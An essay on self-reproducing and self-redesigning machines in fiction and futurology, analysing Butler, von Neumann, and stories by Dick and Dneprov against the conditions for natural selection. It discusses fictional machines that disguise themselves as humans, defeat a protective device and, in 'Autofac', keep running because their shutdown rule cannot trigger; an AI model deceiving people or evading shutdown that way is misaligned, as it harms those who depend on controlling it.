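# Machines that evolve beyond their makers' designs in twentieth-century fiction and futurology

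## What a machine needs in order to evolve

Between the 1950s and the 1990s, novelists, essayists and scientists described machines that reproduce, change and compete without human direction. The American writer Philip K. Dick wrote stories about weapons and factories that rebuild themselves. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a planet where small, simple machines had outlasted large, clever ones. Physicists disagreed about the fate of spacecraft that copy themselves from star to star, engineers debated the danger of microscopic machines that multiply out of control, and the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast competition among machine minds. Most of these writers called the process evolution, but they used the word for several different processes, which need different things to work.

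In *The Units of Selection*, the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced the process that Charles Darwin described in 1859 to three principles. Individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the subject. The principles do not refer to cells or genes and apply to any replicator, meaning anything that copies itself or is copied by something else, so that its kind can multiply. Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs because inherited differences affect how many copies each variant leaves.

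A small advantage is enough. If one of a thousand self-copying machines has a slightly better grip that lets it leave 10% more copies per generation than each of the others, and its offspring inherit that grip, then after *n* generations the ratio of better grippers to ordinary machines is 1.1ⁿ to 999.

| Generation | Share of the population with the better grip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.26% |
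| 50 | 10.5% |
| 73 | 51% |
| 100 | 93% |
| 121 | 99% |

An observer would hardly notice the variant for fifty generations, but over the next fifty it takes over. The ratio of variant to ordinary machines is the same whether the whole population is growing rapidly or a shortage of metal holds it at a thousand. A variant that begins as one in a million still needs only 145 generations to reach half the population, twice as long as in this case. These figures describe the average course, and chance can end a line early. If the ordinary machines only just replace themselves, and the number of copies each machine leaves varies at random, the line of a single machine with a better gripper will die out by chance more than four times in five. A trait of this kind may have to arise several times before it spreads.

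A variant machine cannot take over the population if any one of Lewontin's conditions is missing. If a thousand machines are identical, no variant exists to spread. If a variant makes more copies only because it is near a rich heap of scrap, its copies will do no better than other machines once they move away, so the advantage does not compound. If the variant differs only in its paint, and paint does not affect copying, its share of the population changes only by chance.

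Inheritance also requires enough copying fidelity, the accuracy with which offspring reproduce their parent's plan. In the example, if one copy in eleven loses the better grip, the loss exactly cancels the 10% gain, and if more copies lose it, the variant dwindles. Copying must not be perfect, though, because then no new variants would appear.

Destruction alone can look like natural selection. When a battle wrecks the flimsier half of a robot army, the surviving half is sturdier on average than the original army. This is attrition, the removal of weaker types by destruction or breakdown, whether or not the survivors reproduce. If they do not reproduce, attrition can only select among the types already present, and it stops when one type is left.

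### Selection, redesign and acquired improvements

Suppose a self-copying machine keeps sinking into sand. Under natural selection, copying errors give some offspring wider feet and others narrower ones, and the wide-footed machines leave more copies. Under directed redesign, a designer, human or machine, works out how wide the feet need to be and writes that width into the plan for the next model. Under Lamarckian inheritance, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a machine passes on improvements it acquired or chose during its lifetime. The machine widens its own feet while in service, and its offspring are built with wide feet from the start.

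Writers have confused natural selection with other processes from the beginning. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020), a history of the idea of reproducing machines, quotes a passage that the American botanist Asa Gray published in 1860, within a year of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Gray compared species to boats. People alter their boats as circumstances require, he wrote, and if boats could breed, their offspring would inherit the alterations. Old boats wear out or sink, people choose the best for each use and improve them further, and in time the primitive boat gives rise to the skiff and the sloop. Gray called this whole process natural selection. But the alterations are directed redesign, their passage from a refitted boat to its offspring is Lamarckian inheritance, and the sinking of bad boats is attrition. Natural selection would occur only if some kinds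 of boat left more offspring than others.

The distinction between directed redesign and natural selection matters because it affects both how fast machines can change and whose purposes the changes serve. A designer who understands the problem can reach in one step what takes the better grippers in the example some seventy generations, and can jump to a form that has no workable intermediates. Natural selection requires no understanding, but every stage along the way has to function. Directed redesign produces traits that suit the designer's aims, so far as the designer gets things right. Natural selection spreads whatever raises the number of copies, even if nobody wanted it and it defeats what the machines were built for. The two can also occur together. If many machines redesign their own offspring and some of the designs multiply faster, the variation comes from foresight, but copying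 success still determines which designs spread.

### Butler and the magazine stories

Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, was the first writer to apply Darwin's theory to machines at any length. His letter "Darwin Among the Machines" appeared in a Christchurch newspaper in June 1863 under the name Cellarius, and is now easiest to find in *Canterbury Pieces*. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life beside the animals and plants. He writes that watches descend from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and may one day drive clocks to extinction. He predicts that machines will become to humans what humans are to horses and dogs, and urges people to destroy every machine while they can.

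Butler wrote that usefulness to people has done for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. Engineers supply the variation, workshops supply the inheritance by building to an existing pattern, and customers do the selecting. This is closer to cattle breeding than to evolution in the wild, and it depends on people throughout. Butler conceded that machines would need people to reproduce them until they developed reproductive organs of their own. Two years later, in the essay "Lucubratio Ebria", he distinguished chance from foresight, writing that the lower animals owed their limbs to chances they could not control, whereas people deliberately add tools to their bodies.

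Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) contains a fuller version of his argument. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin 2018) explains that Butler dropped the requirement that a machine build its own double. He reasoned that plants count as reproducing even though they need bees to pollinate them, and that most machines are made with the help of other machines. On this view, the whole society of machines reproduces, with human beings as its pollinators. People keep serving it because each improvement is profitable. Butler's irony makes it hard to know how far he meant any of this, and critics still disagree about whether he was supporting Darwin or mocking him. Whatever he intended, the economic mechanism he describes can work without machines wanting anything, as long as manufacturers keep profiting from better machinery.

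Alfred Marshall, later one of the founders of modern economics, described a purer case of natural selection among machines. In a paper of about 1867 for a Cambridge discussion club, he imagined a machine with wheels and bands for a brain that could learn from experience. It might make others like itself, with slight accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and keep running longest. Marshall did not say that they would also make more copies, but this is implicit, since a machine that runs longer has more time to reproduce. Taylor and Dorin report that the paper was not published until 1994, so it could not have influenced the fiction.

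*An Afterword to "Rise of the Self-Replicators"* (Taylor, 2024) adds *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), by the Hungarian satirist Frigyes Karinthy, to the history of self-replicating machines. In it, musical machines assemble their successors in a factory. Six or seven workers build each new machine, examining every part and leaving no flaw. Karinthy presented this as an improvement on biological birth. It is a better way to make machines, but such careful inspection would also remove the accidental variation that natural selection requires.

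In the American pulp magazines of the following decades, machines commonly design their own successors. S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", which *Weird Tales* published in 1929, is the earliest pulp story Taylor knows of that deals explicitly with machines evolving over long ages. Wright's machines stop needing people to service them, then reproduce, then design their offspring, and the human race dies out. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, notes that Wright, like Butler, thought that only destroying the world's machinery could prevent this, in his case through a ruinous war.

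John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) is a gentler story that uses the same mechanism. People and intelligent machines live together in peace until invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines respond by designing a more intelligent machine, which designs a better one, and the series continues until its last member repels the invasion. By then the humans are dead. Before dying, one of the last two people takes comfort in the thought that machines leap ahead overnight, while flesh needs thousands of years for a single step.

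Campbell's claim about speed is sound, but it applies to directed redesign. In his story, each machine designs the next, and there is no population in which some variants copy themselves more than others. This process fails under different conditions from natural selection. It stops at the first machine that cannot design a better one, and a mistake about what counts as better passes straight to the next model because there is no competing line to expose it.

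### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

None of these writers explained how a machine could build another as complex as itself. Common sense suggests that it could not, since a machine tool is usually more complicated than what it makes. A machine that copies itself also seems to need a complete plan of itself. Because the plan is part of the machine, it must contain a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

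In September 1948, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann presented a solution in a lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a machine floating in a reservoir among loose parts of about a dozen kinds. The machine has three units and carries a set of instructions, which later writers usually picture as a tape.

1. The builder reads a tape, gathers loose parts and assembles whatever machine the tape describes.
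2. The copier takes a tape and makes a duplicate of it, mark for mark, without acting on what the marks mean.
3. The controller runs the other two in order. It has the builder construct the new machine, has the copier duplicate the tape, inserts the duplicate into the new machine and cuts the result loose.
4. The designer now writes a tape describing the builder, copier and controller together, and puts it into the machine. The builder produces a second set of the three units, the copier produces a second tape, and the controller joins them. The product is identical to the original and can do the same again.

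The regress disappears because the tape describes only the three units, not itself. The copier duplicates the tape for the offspring. Taylor and Dorin consider this double use of the tape, as instructions and as an object to copy, central to the design. Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, although biologists worked out the details only some years after the lecture. Von Neumann compared the instructions to a gene.

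The arrangement also explains why a change on the tape is inherited. If the tape describes an extra device besides the three units, such as a drill, an accident might alter a mark in that section so that it describes a longer drill. The builder reads the altered tape and gives the offspring a longer drill. The copier duplicates the tape, including the error, so the offspring passes the longer drill on to its own offspring. If the accident had bent the parent's drill without changing the tape, the offspring would not have inherited the bend. An error in the section describing the builder, copier or controller will usually leave the offspring sterile. Von Neumann therefore expected most mutations to be lethal and located the harmless, heritable ones in the part of the tape that describes the extra device.

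Von Neumann's machine therefore does not have Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit changes acquired during a parent's lifetime. If the machine sharpened its drill in service, its offspring would still have the old drill unless it could also write the improvement onto the tape. In lectures in 1949 von Neumann considered the alternative, a machine that inspects an existing object, lists its parts and builds another like it. He preferred the tape because copying a line of marks is much simpler than examining a three-dimensional mechanism. A machine that reproduced by inspecting itself would pass on all its acquired changes, including repairs, improvements and damage.

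Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complexity can make only things simpler than themselves, so each generation is simpler than the last. Machines above that level can make others as complex as themselves or more so. The builder and copier can stay the same, because a longer tape can describe a more complex device.

Von Neumann's first design for a self-reproducing machine left out a good deal. The parts it needs float ready-made within reach, so the machine never has to find or refine ore. He put off the question of fuel and died in 1957 without returning to it. Taylor and Dorin point out that the design also has no means of repair, and that almost any outside damage would disable it. The one version he worked out in detail exists on an abstract grid of squares, or cells, that change state according to fixed rules, where nothing breaks unless somebody interferes.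 Even there the plan is enormous. The first working version, which Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published in 1995 with somewhat modified rules, has a body of 6,329 cells and a tape of 145,315. If a physical machine copied a tape of that length with one random error per 100,000 marks, about three copies in four would contain a mistake.

These omissions affect whether the machine would evolve. The tape provides variation and inheritance, but not differences in reproduction. In a reservoir with unlimited parts and no need for fuel, a machine with a long drill multiplies exactly as fast as one with a short drill. Von Neumann set aside scarcity, breakdown and the need for energy, which would make one design leave more copies than another. He knew that surroundings matter, and insisted that nobody can call an automaton good or bad without saying where it operates. Marshall's sketch has no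 account of copying, but its machines do compete for fuel.

### Copiers, evolvers and manufacturers

Taylor and Dorin sort designs for self-copying machines by the purpose people had in mind for them. A standard-replicator only builds faithful copies of itself. An evo-replicator can also pass on variations, so natural selection can adapt its descendants to new conditions. A maker-replicator manufactures goods to order as well as copies of itself.

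A maker-replicator, a self-copying machine built to do useful work, is economically attractive because whoever pays for the first machine gets the rest by doubling. The German inventor John Adolphus Etzler had the idea in 1833, before Darwin published anything on evolution. According to Taylor, Etzler based his calculations for a paradise without work on machines whose number would grow tenfold every year. In 1956, Edward Moore proposed self-copying factories that people would harvest for raw materials. Engineers in this tradition generally regard evolution as a danger, because a machine that acquires new abilities may stop doing the work it was built for. Researchers who build evo-replicators, mostly in software, hope for those new abilities. Von Neumann wanted machines that would do useful work and whose descendants would manage harder work than their ancestors, a design Taylor and Dorin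 call an evo-maker-replicator.

Wright's and Campbell's machines do not fit neatly into this scheme. They resemble evo-replicators in that they reproduce and their descendants far surpass them, but they improve by design, whereas evo-replicators are defined by natural selection acting on heritable variation. An engineer could try to stop Marshall's machines from changing by making their copying perfect, but this would not work on Campbell's, because each machine in his series sets out to build something different from itself.

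## Weapons that redesign themselves: Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety"

Campbell's machines improve one at a time, with no competing line to expose a bad design. In Dick's *Second Variety* (1953), several lines of self-designing machines fight at the same time, and the enemy shoots those that fail. Taylor and Dorin call the story the most explicit treatment of machine self-reproduction and evolution in early science fiction. Its characters talk about evolution, but the process more closely resembles a weapons program that continues without its human staff.

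### From technicians to factories

The Soviet Union and a Western bloc have been at war for six years. Bombing has turned most of North America and Europe to ash, the Western governments have moved to a Moon base, and their remaining troops hide in bunkers. The Soviets have almost won when the West brings in the claws. These are small metal spheres on treads that sense body heat, run up a man and cut his throat with spinning blades.

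Dick tells the history of the claws, which spans less than a year, through the thoughts of Major Joseph Hendricks as he crosses the ash to answer a Soviet request for talks. The first claws came from automatic factories deep under Soviet-held territory, which had once made atomic projectiles. They were slow, and Soviet soldiers destroyed them almost as fast as they crawled out of the ground. The best technicians on the Moon kept improving the designs, and later claws were bigger and faster. Some flew, some jumped, and some buried themselves in the ash and waited. They began slipping into bunkers whenever a soldier raised the lid. In time they could repair themselves, and by then nobody wanted to go near the factories, so people left the machinery to run alone.

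About a week before the story opens, the Soviets discover that the factories have begun designing new types of their own, which Hendricks's side has failed to notice. Dick never shows how this started. The only explanation comes from Rudi Maxer, a Polish conscript in the Soviet army, who blames the West for letting the claws build and repair themselves while making them more and more intricate. On his walk, Hendricks sees a squat robot with waving arms pass him, of a kind he has never seen before, and he goes on. The technicians had been bringing out new models for months, so a soldier had no reason to be alarmed by an unfamiliar one.

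### Design without copying errors

A factory in the story takes over the technicians' work. It designs a new kind of claw and makes hundreds of copies, so variation comes from design, not from copying errors. Every David, the variety that looks like a small boy, has the same face and the same teddy bear. A young woman called Tasso jokes that they are perfect socialism, since all the citizens are interchangeable. In Lewontin's terms, a variety has inheritance but no variation, so natural selection cannot act within it.

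Selection could act between varieties, because soldiers shoot some kinds more readily than others. But success in the field would also have to raise the number of copies, and Dick gives no sign that it does. Suppose two factories each make a hundred machines a day, and every day soldiers shoot nine in ten of the first kind and half of the second. On the first evening, ten of the first kind and fifty of the second are left. Attrition then raises the ratio from five to one to about nine to one, where it levels off because each factory still adds a hundred machines every morning. If the survivors did the copying, the ratio would grow fivefold every round and the first kind would soon disappear.

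The underground factories can change their designs in response to losses only if information about those losses gets back to them. One possible source is the bodies of the people the claws kill. The small claws saw each body into pieces and carry them off, while a larger robot with eyepieces directs the work. A factory designing an imitation man would have a use for those pieces, though Dick does not say where they go. If the factories do learn which designs got through and which failed, they can drop the failures and improve the rest, which would be directed redesign based on battlefield tests.

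The story contains a joke about how the claws evolve. A lizard exactly the color of the ash runs across a rock. Klaus Epstein, an Austrian conscript who later turns out to be a claw, calls it perfect adaptation and says it proves Lysenko right. Lysenko was the Soviet agronomist who championed Lamarckian inheritance. Natural selection explains the lizard better, but Lysenko's doctrine is nearly right about the claws, since their form changes in response to need and the next batch has the improvement from the start.

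Even so, Dick does not quite describe Lamarckian inheritance. Some of the little claws learn to hide in the ash, which sounds like an improvement acquired in service, but a claw has no offspring to inherit it. Unless the factory adopts the trick, it is lost with the machine that learned it. The joke is weak evidence by itself, because Klaus is posing as a Soviet soldier, and a real one might well have made it in 1953.

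### How the varieties pass for human

The bladed spheres had limited success because, as Klaus explains, soldiers shot anything that looked like a machine as soon as they saw it. The new varieties look like people a soldier would let in.

Variety One is a towering soldier with one leg, a crutch and an arm in a sling, who knocks at bunkers and begs for shelter. It overran the whole north wing of the Soviet line before anyone understood what was happening. The Soviets then sent photographs of it to their other units, but they thought it was the only type, so the photographs didn't protect them from Variety Three, the David, who asks passing soldiers if he can come along. Soldiers took the Davids in and tried to feed them. Once one David is inside a bunker, it lets the rest in.

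Biologists call this kind of deception aggressive mimicry. *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins* describes it as involving a mimic, the model it copies, and a dupe that finds the model attractive or harmless. The Wounded Soldier has a rough counterpart among birds. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* quotes the English poet Turberville, who wrote in 1575 that the shrike cries pitifully from its perch so that other birds will think it is in distress and gather round.

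A successful mimic needs to copy only the features its dupe checks, as Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024) note in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, a study of predatory female fireflies that answer the flashes of males of another species and try to eat those that approach. The David that follows Hendricks is a poor copy of a boy in several ways. Its face is blank, it refuses food, it looks eight but gives its age as thirteen, and it says it has been waiting "to catch things". Hendricks explains all of this by causes such as radiation, shock or mutation. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) separates the human likeness a machine possesses from the human qualities people attribute to it, and Hendricks attributes many such qualities to the David in this scene.

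Over the radio, the machines need even less to pass as human. When Hendricks calls his own bunker, a flat voice answers to his lieutenant's name, and later another answers to a corporal's. Static hides anything else that might give them away. He sensibly tests them by ordering them to the surface, but they only repeat that he should come down. He starts down the steps anyway and meets the Davids coming up.

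A disguise becomes less effective once its targets know about it. The male fireflies in the Mexican forest were wary, often hovering and exchanging signals without coming closer. Only nine of the 92 observations of hunting females ended in a capture, all on the female's first attack of the night. Maquitico and colleagues see this as an arms race, in which each side's improvement pushes the other to improve. Dick's soldiers respond to the first disguises by suspecting one another, and Klaus and Tasso exploit that suspicion.

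Klaus shoots Rudi, says he heard Rudi whirr, and announces that he has killed the missing Second Variety, but the corpse is flesh and bone. Hendricks blames the killing on fear, which seems to him a human failing, and stops Tasso from shooting Klaus. She later drags Hendricks away from the overrun bunker, and when Klaus limps after them she shoots him, and gears fly out. Exposing him as a machine makes her seem more human. Hendricks shows her his escape ship, which has a single seat, and tells her where the Moon Base is and which flares will bring her in. After she has gone, he reads the number four on the plate inside Klaus's head, and then a line of identical Tassos comes toward him over the ash.

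Natural selection would probably have struggled to produce these disguises by small steps. The firefly already had a lantern and answered flashes, so a slightly better imitation might catch a few more males. But a sphere with the beginnings of a face would still look like a machine, and soldiers would shoot it. A rough human outline might help a little at dusk or at a distance, but there are many steps between a sphere and a child, and soldiers would shoot the machines at most of them. The factories can skip those steps because they design ahead, though which disguises succeed still depends on the soldiers' judgment.

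Dick seems to have cared more about the disguises than about the evolution. In a 1976 note in *Complete Stories 3*, he wrote that his grand theme, who is human and who only masquerades as human, emerges most fully in this story. Barlow (1991), in *Victimized Victimizers*, quotes Dick's description of an android as a thing "somehow generated to deceive us in a cruel way". Christian Duguay's film *Screamers* (1995) adapts the story, using a script by Dan O'Bannon. According to the website Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick preferred the script's ending to his own.

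### A new species or machines with a job

Hendricks wonders aloud whether the new claws are the beginning of a new species, "the race to come after man". Rudi answers that they are mechanical killers with a job. Hendricks grants that it seems so for now, but says their real potential may begin to show when there are no humans left to destroy.

Darwin called varieties incipient species, and Dick's title may play on the phrase. Rudi still has the stronger case, because the claws do not breed and depend on factories to produce the next generation. Hendricks could reply, as Butler did in *Erewhon*, that machines may reproduce as a whole society. The factories and claws do sustain themselves together, but no factory in the story builds another factory, so the whole system does not multiply.

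The lead lining makes the question of purpose more pressing. Western soldiers wear a wristband called a tab, which emits short, hard radiation that disables any claw that comes near. Klaus explains that the new varieties are lined with lead, so the tab no longer affects them. It still works on the older claws, which stop a few feet from Hendricks or trail behind him as he walks toward his bunker, but the Davids attack.

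Vanderbilt University Libraries' *Second Variety*, a short guide to the story, describes the machines as exceeding their programmed limits. The lead lining does defeat a limit, but nothing in the story places that limit in the claws' program. The technicians built the claws to track down warm bodies and kill them, and protected their own side with a separate device, a transmitter tab worn on the wrist. For a factory designing claws to reach more people, the tab was one more defense to get around, like a sentry or a bunker lid. Rudi says that the claws are carrying out the original idea. He is right about what the technicians built, but they intended the claws to kill only the enemy, and that restriction is lost.

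### One variety against the others

Tasso's bomb is harder to reconcile with Rudi's view. She throws it at the entrance of Hendricks's bunker, and it knocks out most of the claws there, including the Davids. "We designed it," she tells him, and he assumes she means the Soviets. At the end he sees the same bomb on each of the approaching Tassos. He concludes that the Second Variety made it to destroy the other varieties, and that the machines have begun to design weapons against each other.

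If he is right, a factory has now designed a weapon to counter those of other factories, whereas all the earlier varieties were designed to counter human defenses. The other factories then have a reason to respond with new designs of their own, and this arms race could continue after all the humans were dead.

Hendricks is too sure that the machines built the bomb to use against each other. The bomb also won his trust and helped a Tasso get to the Moon, so it would have been useful even if the machines were still designed only to kill people. In the last scene, a Wounded Soldier and several Davids advance on him alongside two Tassos, and none of the machines attacks another.

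There are reasons to doubt Tasso's earlier claim that each variety comes from a different factory and that the varieties seem to communicate little. She is a machine made to deceive, and she says this to cast suspicion on Hendricks. Davids and Wounded Soldiers also pour out of the same bunker together. The number plates run in one series across the four factories, which suggests that the factories share at least a list.

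Dick settled the matter in *Jon's World*, a sequel that reached his agent on October 21, 1952, eighteen days after *Second Variety*, and appeared in 1954. Two men in a time ship fly over the Earth late in the war and see fifty or sixty identical Wounded Soldiers hobbling along a road. A group of Tassos rushes at the soldiers, and one throws a bomb. Ryan, the senior traveler, explains that claws fighting claws made up the major part of the war. A few claws followed the humans to the Moon, but the people there had already identified the four types and were ready. The fighting on Earth ended when the last claw was destroyed, and humans gradually returned.

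So Hendricks was right that the machines would compete, but wrong that they would be the race to come after man. Natural selection between lines of machines would ordinarily leave a winner, the line that was best at destroying the others and kept multiplying. All of them can vanish only if they destroy one another faster than the factories replace them. Dick does not explain what became of the factories, though he took up the question of their supplies in "Autofac". The fighting also appears to have destroyed the claws without improving them. Dick has Ryan say that there were only four types, the number Hendricks had already met, so redesign seems to have stopped just when the varieties most needed it.

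The sequel, *Jon's World*, has a different timeline. In *Second Variety* the claws appear about five years into the war, while in *Jon's World* the war is already under way in 2030 and the claws first appear in 2051. The sequel is therefore better evidence of what Dick expected to happen than of what happened to Hendricks's world.

*Jon's World* also describes a history without the claws. The travelers have come to steal the papers of Schonerman, who developed the first practical artificial brain, and they accidentally kill him while escaping. When they stop again in 2051, the war has just ended and nobody has heard of claws. An English physicist named Dowling had experimented with self-governing mines, but the mines could not repair themselves and the government abandoned them.

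In *Second Variety* a corporal says that if the West had not invented the claws, the Soviets would have. In the sequel, the loss of one man's notes keeps both sides from building them for more than twenty years. That seems like too much to depend on one researcher, and Ryan half expects somebody else to rediscover the brain. The failure of Dowling's mines is easier to believe, because a weapon too dangerous for its own mechanics to approach will eventually break down if it cannot repair itself.

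## Competition for raw materials: "Autofac" and "Crabs on the Island"

In *Autofac*, which reached his agent by October 1954 and appeared in *Galaxy* in November 1955, Dick put automatic factories in a world where ore is running out, a problem he never mentions for the claws' factories. Three years later the Soviet physicist Anatoly Mitskevich, under the pen name Anatoly Dneprov, published *Crabs on the Island*, in which an engineer deliberately uses a shortage of metal to breed weapons. In both stories scarcity, which von Neumann had set aside, determines which machines last.

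### A shutdown condition that blocks itself

In "Autofac", a planetwide network of automatic factories took over the supply of civilian goods early in a war called the Total Global Conflict. Five years later the war is over, but the bombing has destroyed all knowledge of how to give the network orders. Driverless trucks still bring food, clothing and razor blades to the settlements, and the factories still dig up whatever ore remains.

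Three men try to make contact with the factory network. They smash a delivery, and the truck unloads an identical one. They put the cartons back on the truck, and it dumps them on the road again. At last they pretend that the milk disgusts them and write on the complaint form that it is "pizzled", a nonsense word that no laboratory test can check. A talking machine comes to the settlement to ask what the word means, and one of the men, O'Neill, asks it to shut the network down. It replies that the shutdown cycle can begin only when the network's output duplicates production elsewhere. Its sampling finds none, so the factories keep running.

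This is a reasonable rule for a relief agency, which ought to stop once people can supply themselves. But the network controls all the equipment for making synthetic milk, there are no cows, and its search teams take the ore anybody else would need to start a workshop. Its normal operation therefore keeps people from supplying themselves, which is the only thing that would shut it down. Dick wrote in 1976 that he had been thinking fully automated factories might begin to show the survival instinct of living things. In the first half of the story, a badly chosen stopping rule has the same effect without any such instinct.

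The settlers get no further by force than by argument. When O'Neill once shorted out the fence around the Chicago factory, the factory responded with directed redesign, replacing the fence with a better one. When the settlers beat the talking machine to pieces, a repair team carries off every fragment and an exact duplicate comes through the door. O'Neill, who takes no part in the beating, says that it will only teach the network to build more defenses. The duplicate tells the settlers that the intake of raw material is dangerously low, which gives O'Neill his plan.

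### The tungsten trap

The survivors use each factory's missed deliveries to work out which metals it lacks. Detroit and Pittsburgh are both short of tungsten, and their equipment overlaps in at least one sector. The settlements gather tungsten from cutting tools, surgical instruments, switches and magnets, and O'Neill has it piled at a spot equally far from both factories.

A Pittsburgh search machine finds the heap of metal and signals others, and ten minutes later ore carts begin hauling it away. They have almost finished when a search machine from Detroit smashes into the leading cart, and both factories send reinforcements and then guns.

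Until then the machines of different factories had ignored one another. Each factory had its own territory, and O'Neill had earlier watched a search machine steer around another factory's carts. He describes the factories as "raw material-tropic", meaning that they reach toward ore as a plant grows toward light. Dick does not suggest that anyone instructed them to fight. They normally left each other alone and collected whatever they lacked, but the heap of tungsten made it impossible to do both.

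The war spreads as the two factories line up allies, and all deliveries to the settlements stop. Thirteen months later San Francisco is sending bombs that circle like hawks, and Atlanta has sent machines that bore through the ground into its enemies' lower levels. O'Neill's wife says the last bombs were better than anything people had in their own war. The factories are deliberately redesigning their weapons in an arms race that goes further than the one Hendricks inferred from a single bomb in "Second Variety".

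Scarcity also destroys the Kansas City factory. A damaged cart returns slowly with a few scraps torn from wrecked machines while a hawk circles overhead. Because the factory needs the metal, it opens its door, and the hawk follows the cart inside and explodes.

By this time the settlers are growing wheat, making rough clothing and hammering out their own tools. The network's shutdown rule required this kind of outside production, but people began it on a significant scale only after the deliveries stopped.

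### Do the autofacs evolve?

O'Neill believes that the factories are equal in all respects. If he is right, the war begins with no differences for natural selection to act on. Differences appear later, since one factory has hawks and another has borers, but for most of the story no factory builds another. The war is therefore one of attrition, which removes the weaker factories without giving the stronger ones any offspring.

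In the last scene of "Autofac", the factory is shown reproducing. Deep under the ruins, O'Neill and Morrison cut through a floor and glimpse an assembly line still at work. The line feeds a nozzle hidden in the rocks, which shoots pellets into the sky at slightly different angles. Each pellet contains machines smaller than ants. In one pellet that has been on the ground for some time, the machines are well on the way to building a miniature copy of the factory.

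Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the engineering literature, suggest that a modern reader might take these metal seeds for self-replicating nanorobots. They point out that Dick finished the story before Edward Moore published his plan for self-copying factories in 1956. They also suppose that Dick had probably read von Neumann on replication, because he wrote about von Neumann's game theory. That is possible, but Dick didn't need von Neumann's work to write the story. Seeds are a familiar idea, and Dick's machines reproduce by growing from a small package, a method von Neumann never described.

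A factory that built its copy next door would have to share exhausted mines with it, and one bomb could destroy them both. Scattering seed pellets avoids both problems, though most of the pellets are wasted. O'Neill finds one crushed against the mountainside because the nozzle happened to point that way. The waste may not matter much. If the nozzle fires every ten seconds, it launches 8,640 pellets a day, and if one in a thousand lands where there is enough metal, eight or nine new factories begin every day.

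The seeds are also scattered at random, regardless of the old territories. Those that land close together will need the same ore, so the next generation of factories may compete from the start, without anyone laying out a heap of tungsten. O'Neill wonders whether some of the pellets might escape the Earth's gravity. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity* describes the ending as a vision of seeds launched into space, but in Dick's story this is only O'Neill's guess.

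The seeds provide inheritance, since O'Neill recognizes the shape of the parent factory in the tiny one. Dick shows no copying errors and does not say whether the seeds carry the designs the factories worked out during the war. If they do, the inheritance is Lamarckian, and the new factories will start with hawks and borers.

A difference in the ability to make seeds would matter more than any weapon. If only the Kansas City factory had a seed line, every new factory would descend from it and have one too, while the factories without one died out. That would be natural selection, even though the successful trait came from directed redesign. Dick doesn't indicate whether the other factories also make seeds, so one can say only that, on the last page, his factories acquire the means to evolve.

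### One crab and a stock of metal

The machines in Dneprov's story reproduce from the first night. An engineer named Cookling and his assistant Bud, both from the military, land on an equatorial island less than two miles across. Their ship will return in twenty days. Seven of their ten crates hold ingots of iron, copper and zinc. The two men spend three days wheeling the ingots around the island in a luggage barrow, burying some and leaving the rest in heaps, some mixed and some of a single metal. The last crate contains one small metal crab. Cookling tells Bud they have come to test Darwin's theory.

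The crab weighs no more than ten pounds in the 1968 English translation and no more than three kilograms in the Bulgarian one, *Раци плъзват из острова*. A mirror on its back gathers sunlight to charge its battery. It cuts pieces from the ingots with an electric arc, feeds them into its mouth, draws out finished parts and assembles them on a platform under its body. Sand provides the silicon for its solar cells, so only the three metals can run out. By the next morning there are two crabs, and by evening eight.

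Cookling explains over dinner that the crabs are meant to be dropped secretly into enemy territory, where they would turn every tank, gun and aircraft into more crabs. He expects their number to multiply by eight each day and exceed ten million after ten days, which would take 30,000 tons of metal. The weight is right for ten million crabs of three kilograms each, but he overestimates the time. At that rate, a single crab would lead to a population of more than ten million on the eighth day and more than a billion on the tenth. Two years earlier, Moore had calculated that one factory, with the number doubling only once a year, would become more than a billion in thirty years, and warned that the factories would soon fill the oceans and continents.

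After four days the crabs have spread over the whole island, and by Cookling's figures there are more than four thousand. That many would contain about twelve tons of metal, which is a lot for two men to have moved with a barrow, so the real number may be lower.

On the fifth day about twenty crabs crowd into a pit where Bud had buried some zinc. As in *Autofac*, the first fight is over one scarce metal. A crab that seems to Bud quicker and stronger than the others pulls a block away from a rival. The rival climbs on top of it and attacks, but falls on its back, and the first crab cuts it to pieces and feeds them into its mouth. Within minutes a new crab steps off the winner's platform.

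### Copies of copies

Bud objects that if the crabs only reproduce themselves, they are all the same, and none of them can be the fittest. Cookling answers that no factory can make even two identical balls for a bearing, and a crab is far more complicated. Each crab compares its offspring with its own body, not with the original design, so small errors can build up from one generation to the next. Most errors will be useless or harmful, but a few will happen to make a crab stronger, faster or simpler. A crab that can't reproduce will become raw material for those that can. Cookling therefore plans to wait until the ingots are gone and the crabs start eating one another, rather than draw a better model himself.

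The crabs in "Crabs on the Island" meet all of Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. They vary because copying is inexact, their differences affect which of them get the metal they need to reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents because each crab builds copies of itself. In "Second Variety" the machines that survive a battle do not build the next batch, and in "Autofac" nothing reproduces until the war is over. On the island the winner of a fight builds its offspring out of the loser, so competing successfully is almost the same as reproducing.

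Cookling's crabs copy by inspection, the method von Neumann rejected in favor of a tape, so they can pass on their injuries, a weakness Cookling does not mention. A crab that loses the tip of a claw in a fight may give all its offspring blunt claws, a form of Lamarckian inheritance. The line can continue only if useful errors spread faster than damage accumulates. Since the crabs fight constantly, damage would be common, and Dneprov's plot is plausible only if most wounds are either trivial or fatal.

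### What happens when the ingots run out

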